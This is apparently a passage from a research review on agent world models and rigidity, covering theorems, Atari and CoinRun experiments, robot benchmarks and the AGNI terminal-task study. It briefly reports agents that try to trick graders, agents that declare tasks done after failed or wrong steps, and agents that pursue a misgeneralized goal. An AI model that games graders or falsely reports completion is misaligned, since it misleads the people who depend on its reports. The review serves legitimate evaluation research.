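More pushes give a more precise estimate. Each push adds two sub-goals (push the door, get the required outcome) and the opening commitment adds one, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is then at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. With 100 pushes, or depth 201, it is at most 0.053. Halving this bound takes about four times the depth. Greater depth can also compensate for an unreliable agent. An agent with *δ* = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, still has an error of at most 0.105 if it maintains that rate on goals up to depth 451.

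The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a door stays shut on one push in a thousand and *δ* = 0.1, the error at depth 51 is at most 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions while behaving as if the door always opened. The bound drops below 0.001 only at depths above about 2,200. So an agent can be broadly competent in an environment without having learned about its rare obstacles.

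The result depends on the agent looking ahead. Richens and colleagues' second theorem covers agents that are optimal for goals about the next step but may fail at all longer ones. Such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about how large the transition probabilities are. To get through a door on the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. That action is best whether it works 90% of the time or 40%, provided the alternatives are worse.

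In experiments, the method also worked for agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, which makes the theoretical bound useless for these agents. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

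### Random choices and hidden situations

Real agents often choose with some randomness and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to both cases. For random policies, *δ* must be below one half, because an agent allowed to do half as well as the best could answer every either-or goal by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201.

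Cifuentes's proof extends to partial observation, and it works even if every situation looks the same to the agent. Suppose the robot at the stiff door is blind. If it moves at random for long enough, it will push the door as many times as the goal requires, and the goal has no deadline. Its only real decision is which alternative to choose at the start, and for that it needs to know how often the door opens. The goals therefore test whether the agent knows this probability, and its ability to navigate hardly matters.

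Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the set-up. The goals refer to the true situation, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about that world. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Each goal can be met by either of two sequences, such as "the door opens three times running" or "the door stays shut five times running", whereas the original proof used goals with exponentially many alternatives.

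### How far the theorems reach

The 2025 theorem concerns new goals, but most of the robot and software agent failures described so far come from changed environments. The theorem assumes a stationary environment, so an agent can satisfy it with a perfect model of a building as it used to be. For example, Robot C with a map fixed at the factory could handle every goal until someone locked a door.

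Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each combination of alarm and lock after each action, which is all an agent needs to plan in the building as it stands. But almost any such table is compatible with either the alarm triggering the lock or the lock triggering the alarm, so the agent usually can't predict from the table alone what will happen if an electrician disconnects one of them.

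Both theorems also assume broader success than any test can establish. The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and there are infinitely many mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. An agent that copes with six rearranged tables has met neither theorem's conditions.

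In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2025 theorem starts from an unrealistic assumption. They prove that any suboptimal agent that acts without memory or randomness will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers goals only up to a maximum depth. The theorem would yield an ever more accurate model if the agent kept to one failure rate as goals got deeper, but agents of this kind cannot do that.

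Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. One part of the error limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*, while the other depends on *δ* and remains even at greater depth. The certifier must already know the transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, so the method can check an agent's knowledge in a simulator but can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar environment from the agent.

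Even where the conditions hold, the theorems show only that an agent's behaviour contains certain information, not that the agent computes with it. Imagine a printed list that gives the alternative to back at the stiff door for each value of *r*. The answers switch at *r* = 8, so anyone who reads the list can recover the 80%, but the list makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The version in the conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" describes the theorem better than "need".

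A very capable agent is unlikely to work from a stored list of answers. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical device could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handled a wide sample of them would probably have to compute its answers from something more compact. This argument rests on storage limits and is not part of the proofs. Richens and Everitt write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", meaning a learned causal model. Comprehension as defined here also requires the agent to use the model, and other definitions differ from both.

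Failures are easy to overinterpret too. An agent that keeps pushing at a locked door lacks competence across the range of conditions that includes locked doors, but it may still have an accurate model of much else. Lu and colleagues built agents that planned routes through a maze of 625 positions using a model learned from limited experience. An agent fetched a key and reached a door by a nearly optimal route when both were placed where its model was accurate, but it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed where the model was poor. An observer who saw only the second task might have concluded that the agent had no model at all.

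Failure doesn't reveal what is wrong inside the agent either. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. For example, a robot that keeps pushing at a locked door would be acting sensibly if locked doors eventually gave way. The robot may have that false model, or it may represent the lock correctly and plan badly, and its behaviour on those goals cannot show which.

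## Changing one thing in games and robot tasks

An agent's failure on one set of tasks can have many explanations. Researchers can rule some of them out by training a policy, freezing its weights, and then changing one part of the task.

An early example comes from the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, rebuilt this game and two others so that they could pause play, edit the game state and resume. They launched the ball at 72 different angles, and a trained agent coped with most of them, including some it may never have met in training. They then tested for tunnelling, a strategy in which skilled players clear one column of bricks so that the ball slips through and bounces around above the wall. Earlier researchers had credited trained agents with this strategy. Tosch and colleagues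 removed all but one brick from a column and timed how long the agent took to hit it, repeating the test for every brick on the board. The agent cleared one central column very quickly but took about equally long over most of the others. It apparently responded to the ball without taking the bricks into account, since it kept sending the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like.

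### Making Atari games easier

If an agent does worse after a change, the changed game may just be harder. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem by mostly making games easier. Their HackAtari collection holds over 200 variations of more than 30 Atari games, made by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. One variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. A variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and their coconuts. A variation of Space Invaders shifts the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

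In Pong, agents had learned to rely on the height of the opponent's paddle, and the LazyEnemy variation removes that cue. Software reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory. While the speed is positive, meaning that the ball is travelling towards the agent, the software keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height, so the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball back. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle therefore can't use it to position its own as the ball approaches. The ball is as visible as before and follows the same rules, so the game is no harder for a player who watches the ball.

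Blüml and colleagues tested several types of agent on 32 variations of 17 games, and every type scored clearly lower on the variations than on the originals. SCoBots, which turn the screen into a list of objects and choose actions with a decision tree, lost the least, about 20% overall. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the others, still beat expert human scores on average, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games the researchers examined more closely. The other agents that work directly from pixels, such as DQN and PPO, lost even more.

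The agents that work from a list of objects also help test whether poor vision is to blame, because the list gives them the position of every object. As expected, changing colours hardly affected them, but they still lost a large part of their score under most changes to how a game works.

The researchers also recruited about 130 people online and gave each person one of the 15 games. After 10–15 minutes of practice, they played the original game for 15 minutes and then the variation for 15 minutes. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze's layout. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned safe routes that didn't work in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, these players showed a mild form of the agents' weakness.

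This comparison favours the people somewhat, because they could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation while the agents' weights stayed fixed, and because beginners tend to improve with practice anyway. The researchers also chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail after an arbitrary change. But these limitations don't explain why agents trained on 200 million frames score lower when a game becomes easier.

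### Skilful play towards the wrong target

An agent with a lower score may be flexibly pursuing the wrong target rather than repeating a fixed script. An older experiment with the platform game CoinRun shows the difference.

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only way to score. Software generates so many levels that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few sequences of button presses. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved it to a random place the character could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

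Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*:

*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) *η*(*R*)

Here *p*(τ | *R*) is the probability that an agent pursuing *R* would produce the trajectory, and *η*(*R*) is how plausible *R* is as a goal before seeing the trajectory. The other explanation is that the trajectory came from a mechanism with no goal, such as a recorded sequence of button presses. The trajectory's probability under this explanation, *p*_dev(τ), is the same kind of weighted sum over such mechanisms. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the changed environment while *p*_agt is higher than *p*_dev on average. Whether an agent meets this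 definition depends on which goals and mechanisms count as plausible. The researchers calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world, and for CoinRun they relied on how the agents behaved.

The agents might have been trying to run right or to reach the tall wall at the end, which look the same in an ordinary level. Further tests suggested they were trying to run right. In another game, an agent scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless.

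Training sometimes leaves the right target ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. Its training had never separated colour from shape, so neither choice is clearly a mistake.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more often, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels. Agents trained in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues first trained them with cheese in the top right corner, and had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agents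 stopped heading for the corner.

Success rates alone could have hidden the problem, because an agent that runs to the end of a level often touches the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained with the coin on the right collected it in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental contact by making the coin invisible and counting how often an agent would still have touched it. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so they may not have ignored the coin completely.

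### Moving the object a robot has to fetch

LIBERO-PRO applies the same method to the 40 LIBERO robot tasks, which come in four groups of ten. Zhou and colleagues changed one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 each had 50 attempts per task. Both still succeeded in 79–98% of attempts, depending on the group, when the objects looked different or the instruction was reworded. A robot that replays its training movements would also pass those two tests, because neither requires a new movement. When objects exchanged places or the task changed, both models scored 0% in all four groups.

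π0.5 did better, with 38% success on one group after the objects had exchanged places. That average hides two very different results. On three of the ten tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, the model succeeded in 88–98% of attempts. On at least five others it never succeeded once.

Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond about 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal (*RageVLA*, 2026) worked out from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 centimetres. They then repeated the test on π0.5, with 200 attempts at each distance in each of two directions.

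| Distance moved | π0.5, along the x axis | π0.5, along the y axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

A robot replaying one fixed path would fail once the bottle was moved far enough for the gripper to close beside it. π0.5 still succeeded about 60% of the time when the bottle was moved 14 centimetres, so it must adjust its reach to some extent. In the same set-up, it succeeded in only 19.5% of attempts when objects swapped places. This may be partly because the swap puts another object where the target used to be, while the graded test leaves that place empty. The swap may also move the target further.

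### Tests that no robot could pass

Some failures on these tests don't reflect the robot's ability. At 35 centimetres along the x axis, the object starts out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the y axis, the task files place the basket off the table in four tasks, and a fifth file doesn't load. So half of the attempts at that distance were impossible. π0.5 also failed all the possible ones, so its success rate is zero even when the impossible attempts are excluded.

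The changed-task test had a more serious fault. Suppose the task changes from picking up a bottle to picking up a bowl. LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. The usual test programs therefore told the robot to pick up the bottle but counted only picking up the bowl as a success. In a re-evaluation posted on the project's issue tracker, π0.5 scored 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the right one. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores have this problem, so some of the zeros may come from robots that correctly followed the instruction they were given.

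LIBERO-PRO's most striking result is also its hardest to interpret. In one demonstration, Zhou and colleagues replaced the target bottle with an unrelated object, moved it, removed it, or turned the instruction into nonsense. The arm followed nearly the same path every time. They don't report how many attempts the paths represent, so the demonstration shows that this can happen but not how often. When the bottle was missing, the arm also had no correct response available, because the model outputs only movements and had never learned to decline. Still, the result shows that the arm's path barely depended on seeing the bottle, because otherwise removing it would have changed the path, even though no path could have scored.

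To test whether a robot notices that an object is missing, researchers need to give it a suitable way to respond. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included one in RAX, the system described in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*. In RAX, a language-model agent writes a control program for each robot task. If the program cannot perceive what it needs or plan a movement, it can raise an "Unsure" error, which returns control to the agent. An empty table would be a fair test of RAX because the program could correctly respond by raising this error.

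### Whether the robot could see the change

A robot may also miss a moved bottle because its network can't locate the bottle in an unfamiliar place. That would be a failure of vision, and the robot might act correctly if it saw better. *LIBERO-Plus* helps separate the two explanations, because several of its changes alter the image but not the movement the task requires. The table gives success rates for two of the ten models in the study.

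| Change | Calls for a new movement? | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | no | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Lighting | no | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | no | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Arm's starting pose | yes | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Objects added or target moved | sometimes | 77.1% | 70.4% |

π0 lost 78 points when the camera moved. A robot that blindly replayed its movements would have lost nothing, so π0's movements do depend on the image, and a new viewpoint misleads it. When every camera image was replaced with a black one, success fell almost to zero. When only the main camera was blacked out, leaving the wrist camera, three models still succeeded in 43–67% of attempts.

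These models therefore use their cameras. Several of them lost little performance when the researchers added unfamiliar objects to the scene, but much more when they moved the target. Poor vision could still explain that difference, since the model has to find the target in a new place.

Another LIBERO-Plus test left the scene alone and changed only the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, in both the instruction and the scoring. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object. An unfamiliar arrangement can't explain this failure, because the image hadn't changed. The models may handle language badly, but that can't explain the failure with the moved bottle, where the instruction stayed the same. A learned link between a scene and a movement would explain both failures, though a model could also have two separate faults. Zhang and colleagues'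 work on π0.5 supports the learned-link explanation, because the network registered the object's new position while the arm mostly went to the old one.

Testing one change at a time can also make a model look more robust than it is. If two changes acted independently and each cut the success rate to 80% of its original value, together they would cut it to 64%. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under pairs of changes was consistently lower than this calculation predicts.

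### Robot models in late 2026

The LIBERO-Plus average combines changes that require a new movement with changes that don't, so a model can score well on it and still be rigid. Two recent models reach about 80% without training on the changed tasks. The model in *Libra-VLA* (2026) averages 79.5%, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeds on 80.03% of the 10,030 variations, with one attempt at each.

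Many models still do much worse when objects are moved. PatchWAM, the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), succeeds in 98.4% of attempts at the unchanged LIBERO tasks but in 8.8% when LIBERO-PRO moves the objects. The model in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeds in 93.00% of attempts with reworded instructions and 18.05% with moved objects.

Several newer systems do better. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes VPP2, which predicts how the scene will look over the next few seconds and bases its movements on that prediction. RageVLA receives a list of objects and their positions as well as the camera images, and it learned from demonstrations with rearranged objects. Like RAX, *ASPIRE* (2026) uses programs that a language-model agent writes. RAX's programs locate every object again on each attempt.

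| System | Unchanged tasks | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| PatchWAM | 98.4% | 8.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% |
| VPP2 | 98.8% | 42.3% |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 96% | 59% |
| ASPIRE | not reported | 63.2% |
| RAX, no practice with moved objects | 98.5% | 76.0% |
| RAX, up to five practice attempts with moved objects | 98.5% | 84.4% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. RAX and ASPIRE use depth measurements, which most of the other models lack, and ASPIRE developed most of its programs on the same kind of changed layout used in the test. But the ranking doesn't follow model size. RageVLA has about a sixteenth as many parameters as π0.5 and succeeds almost three times as often when objects are moved.

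Singh and Kanjilal also tested whether RageVLA acts on the positions it receives. They left the camera images correct but gave each object the position of another one in the list. In the original layout, where a replayed movement would have worked, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Removing the list did not reduce success in that layout, so the policy can rely on its other inputs there when the list is missing, but a wrong list usually makes it fail.

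RageVLA instead struggles when objects change appearance. On the group of longest tasks, it then succeeds in 45% of attempts, compared with 92% for π0.5. It was trained on data in which objects changed position but never colour or texture.

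## Software tasks altered before the agent begins

Some of LIBERO-PRO's robot tests were impossible to pass. In software, researchers can catch such faults before testing any agents by checking whether a known solution passes in the altered environment. Singh and colleagues built this check into AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated method for altering tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal.

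AGNI's changes also depend on how an agent solved the task, whereas those in the Atari and robot tests were chosen in advance. A terminal task usually has many solutions, and a change that ruins one may not affect another, so AGNI breaks something the agent's own solution needed.

### How AGNI alters a task

In one original task, the agent must count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a folder of log files. AGNI first has a strong model, GPT-5.5, attempt the task eight times. If at least one attempt passes, GPT-5.5 reads the records and lists the assumptions behind the solutions. These may concern what the agent will find, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, or how the software will respond. For example, an agent that searches the logs for "ERROR" assumes that the files are in UTF-8, the usual text format, which uses one byte per English letter.

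AGNI changed the encoding of the task's logs to UTF-16, which puts a zero byte next to every letter, but kept the file names, log entries, instruction and grader the same. An ordinary search now counts zero matches and gives no error message.

For each altered task, GPT-5.5 also writes a new solution that works in the changed environment. AGNI keeps the task only if this solution passes and the original one fails. GPT-5.5 must also solve the task in at least one of eight fresh attempts without being told about the change, since the task might otherwise be solvable only with inside knowledge. GPT-5.5 then reads these attempts step by step, and AGNI discards the task if, in any of them, GPT-5.5 passed without adapting to the change or tried to trick the grader.

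The agent can recover in any way that achieves the original goal. Singh and colleagues give the example of an output folder that AGNI has made read-only. An agent could restore its own write permission and continue.

In one attempt at the log task, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding as UTF-16 and decoded the files before counting. It reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another attempt, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it ran more searches of the same kind and concluded that the words weren't in the logs.

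### The three measures

Singh and colleagues test each agent on the original task, the altered task, and a disclosed version of the altered task. The disclosed version adds a note of two to six sentences to the instruction, stating what has changed but not how to cope with it. If *P*_base, *P*_novel and *P*_disc are the success rates on these versions, the adaptation gap is *P*_base − *P*_novel, and the other two measures are:

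*disclosure gain* = *P*_disc − *P*_novel

*recovery fraction* = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

Suppose an agent passes 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered ones and 81% of the disclosed ones. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and its recovery fraction is 70%. The agent loses the remaining 9 points even when it is told about the change from the start.

### How seven models did

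Singh and colleagues ran AGNI on three collections of terminal tasks, selecting 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. They gave seven models five attempts at each version, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives success rates on the original and altered tasks, with the share of the original success rate that the model lost in brackets.

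| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 (23%) | 93.2 → 71.7 (23%) | 88.8 → 79.7 (10%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 (34%) | 65.0 → 39.5 (39%) | 75.9 → 46.6 (39%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 (19%) | 83.6 → 58.3 (30%) | 73.8 → 61.4 (17%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 (17%) | 70.2 → 49.3 (30%) | 66.0 → 54.0 (18%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 (63%) | 52.7 → 17.6 (67%) | 28.0 → 13.3 (53%) |
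| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 (51%) | 48.3 → 16.6 (66%) | 40.0 → 16.6 (59%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 (63%) | 32.4 → 10.3 (68%) | 21.1 → 6.9 (68%) |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 (37%) | 63.6 → 37.6 (41%) | 56.2 → 39.8 (29%) |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three collections. The adaptation gap is misleading without the baseline score. On TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 lost 21.5 points and Mistral-Large-3 lost 22.1, but GPT-5.5 started at 93.2% and lost less than a quarter of its successes, while Mistral-Large-3 started at 32.4% and lost about two thirds. The average gap is smallest on Terminal-Bench 2, at 16.5 points, partly because the weaker models had such low baseline scores there.

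Dividing by the baseline makes the models only partly comparable. Mistral-Large-3 and GPT-5.5 succeed on different original tasks, and the tasks a weak model can solve may be easier or harder to adapt than the rest.

A model's rank on the original tasks doesn't reliably predict its rank on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, but more than 12 points lower than both on the altered ones. An engineer who chose between these models by their original scores would have picked the one that did worst of the three when the tasks changed.

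Some failures on altered tasks have causes other than the alteration. In TB-Lite, 10% of Grok-4.20's failed attempts never touched the changed component. Such cases are a small minority for every model.

### What agents gain from being told

On Endless Terminals, the disclosure note closed 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average (59.2% to 82.1% for individual models). So these agents could usually do what the altered task required. Their main difficulty was working out what had changed, which fits the earlier distinction between rigidity and a missing skill.

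An agent given a note on the log task, however, would learn that the files use a different encoding, so it would know both that something is wrong and what the cause is. It would also get the note before spending any turns on the old approach. The recovery fraction therefore can't separate an agent that never notices a problem from one that notices it but can't explain it.

A second benchmark rules out another explanation, that agents simply need more time. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools that failed or behaved unexpectedly, but always left at least one way to reach the right answer. When an agent failed, they either told it briefly what was wrong with the tools or gave it ten more rounds without explanation. Across five models, the explanation raised overall accuracy by 25.5–35.5 points, compared with only 3.5–11.5 points for the extra rounds.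 GPT-5.4-mini reached 84.0% with explanations and 52.0% with extra rounds.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examines agent-written programs that ran unattended in changed environments. It uses the term *detection gap* for failures that set off no alarm, even though the agent could repair them if called. A better repair agent would not help these programs, because nothing would call it.

### From encountering a change to revising a strategy

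To find where undisclosed attempts break down, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of every attempt at the altered Endless Terminals tasks. The labels mark five stages, which the log task can illustrate:

- *Interacted*: the agent uses the changed component, here by searching the log files. Software detects this stage by matching commands.
- *Observed*: the output contains evidence of the change, such as stray zero bytes.
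- *Recognised*: the agent treats that evidence as unexpected.
- *Diagnosed*: the agent identifies the changed condition well enough to respond to it, here by naming the encoding.
- *Revised*: a new approach gets past the obstacle, here by decoding the files, even if the task isn't finished yet.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. Most of the difference between them therefore arose after they had recognised the change.

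An agent can detect a problem and still not fix it, as happened in one Terminal-Bench 2 task. The agent has to recover some lost website edits, including an updated biography. AGNI turned on a feature of Git, a program for tracking versions of files, that reuses earlier decisions about conflicting edits. The saved decision was to keep the old biography. In two attempts, Kimi-2.6 read Git's notice and recognised that the old text was still there. It fetched the new biography from the project's history in one attempt, but in the other it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved, saved the old text and declared the job done.

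Diagnosis seems to help agents pass. When Grok-4.20 changed its approach after a diagnosis, it passed 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it changed its approach without one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 96% and 68%. This is a correlation, and changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix. Agents can also pass with a partial diagnosis. In one task, AGNI added an invisible character to the first line of a script to stop it from starting. GPT-5.4-mini guessed roughly what was wrong, started the script another way, and passed without finding the character.

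The comparison of GPT-5.5 with Grok-4.20 has two weaknesses. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran in a mode that doesn't reason before acting. The labels for recognition and diagnosis also depend on visible evidence that the agent engaged with the problem, so an agent that writes little about its thinking may get less credit than it deserves. This affects the revision figures less because they depend on whether a new approach worked.

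### How much of the gap is rigidity

A low revision rate doesn't prove that an agent is rigid, because Singh and colleagues count a revision only if it gets past the obstacle. Rigidity as defined here is closer to what they call a retry, a step that repeats a failed approach or makes only superficial changes to it. GPT-5.5 retried at least once in 9.8% of its attempts, Mistral-Large-3 in 28.1% and Grok-4.20 in 40.7%. After one retry, the next step was another retry 9% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 45% of the time for Grok-4.20. GPT-5.4-mini retried in only 15.2% of its attempts, but after one retry its next step was another half the time.

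For example, one task was to start a server, which is usually done with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running in the background. AGNI had blocked `nohup` from launching servers. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the launch log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another attempt, it kept issuing launch commands that used `nohup` and never got a working server. A single attempt could have made the model look either adaptable or rigid, because rigidity here is a matter of how often a model gets stuck.

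Many failures involved no repetition. Mistral-Large-3 failed about 76% of its attempts at the altered Endless Terminals tasks and retried in only 28%, so at least 48% of its attempts failed without a retry. Some of these attempts may still have been rigid. An agent that searches the UTF-16 logs once, writes down three zeros and finishes hasn't repeated anything, but it has followed the same steps it would have used on the original files. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished right after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of attempts, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5.

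The models that coped best, GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used 1.4–2.2 more turns on average on the altered tasks than on the originals, while the three weakest models used less than one extra turn. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that the extra turns are a by-product of adapting, since allowing more rounds helped so little.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Many models can write out a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before each action. Singh and colleagues varied this setting for three models on Endless Terminals.

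Between low and high effort, GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its adaptation gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B's success on altered tasks rose from 22.2% to 35.3%, but most of that gain was general competence. It also improved on the original tasks, so its gap shrank only from 52.8 to 48.9 points.

Kimi-2.6 scored highest on altered tasks at medium effort, with 74.7%, compared with 70.8% at high effort. A four-point difference over 140 tasks may be chance, but Kimi-2.6 showed no sign of the steady improvement seen in the other two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ran with reasoning turned off, had the smallest gap of all seven models on Endless Terminals. Longer reasoning evidently isn't necessary for adapting to changes of this size, though it can help a model that adapts badly.

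### GPT-5.5 as author, filter and judge

GPT-5.5 filled every role in AGNI that required a model. It solved the original tasks, proposed the changes, wrote the altered environments, filtered them and labelled the attempts. It was also one of the seven models tested.

AGNI probably overstates GPT-5.5's success rate relative to other models, because it keeps an altered task only if GPT-5.5 passes at least one of eight attempts. A task that GPT-5.5 would pass 10% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of being excluded, so the final collection contains too few of the tasks that GPT-5.5 finds hardest. AGNI applies no such filter for the other models. The changes also target GPT-5.5's own strategies, which could bias the results against it, but this effect seems small because every model used the changed component in at least 90.7% of its attempts at altered tasks. Fixed test scripts determine which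 attempts pass, so GPT-5.5's judgments don't directly affect the success rates, though they do affect the stage labels.

The averages also depend on which tasks Singh and colleagues selected. They chose the final 345 pairs to cover a range of difficulty and realism, so the fall from 84.1% to 53.4% doesn't estimate how much an ordinary software update would lower an agent's performance. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could arise in practice, but it was again rating its own changes. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* provides better evidence that such changes happen. It describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, some needed because outside software had changed since the tasks were written.

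Tian and colleagues put more human effort into checking. Five reviewers spent 20 working days on 1,250 candidate tasks generated by a language model, all of which had already passed a preliminary screening. They removed 144 and revised or regenerated another 110, so about one task in five had a fault worth correcting. AGNI's checks are stricter than that preliminary screening, so its fault rate may be lower, but some of its 345 pairs are probably flawed too.

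Stronger models have also appeared. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27%, running on the same agent software that Singh and colleagues used. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 harder tasks, and the best model listed, GPT-5.6 Sol, passes 34.4% of them. The adaptation gaps of these newer models are unknown and can't be inferred from scores on unaltered tasks, as GPT-5.4-mini's results show.

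### Changing tools instead of assumptions

Other benchmarks from 2026 apply preset kinds of change to the tools an agent can call. A change may not break the agent's own strategy, but this approach makes it easier to compare one kind of change with another.

The simplest change is to a tool's name. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names of tools and their inputs with random labels and removes the documentation, so an agent has to find out what each tool does by trying it. On average, 15 models completed 93% of five-task sessions with ordinary names and 32% with scrambled names, though Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed every session. This tests exploration more than rigidity, because an agent facing unfamiliar labels has no old procedure to fall back on. The benchmark's harder settings reassign the labels between tasks, and *SWE-Shift*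 (2026) similarly changes a coding agent's workspace while the agent is working.

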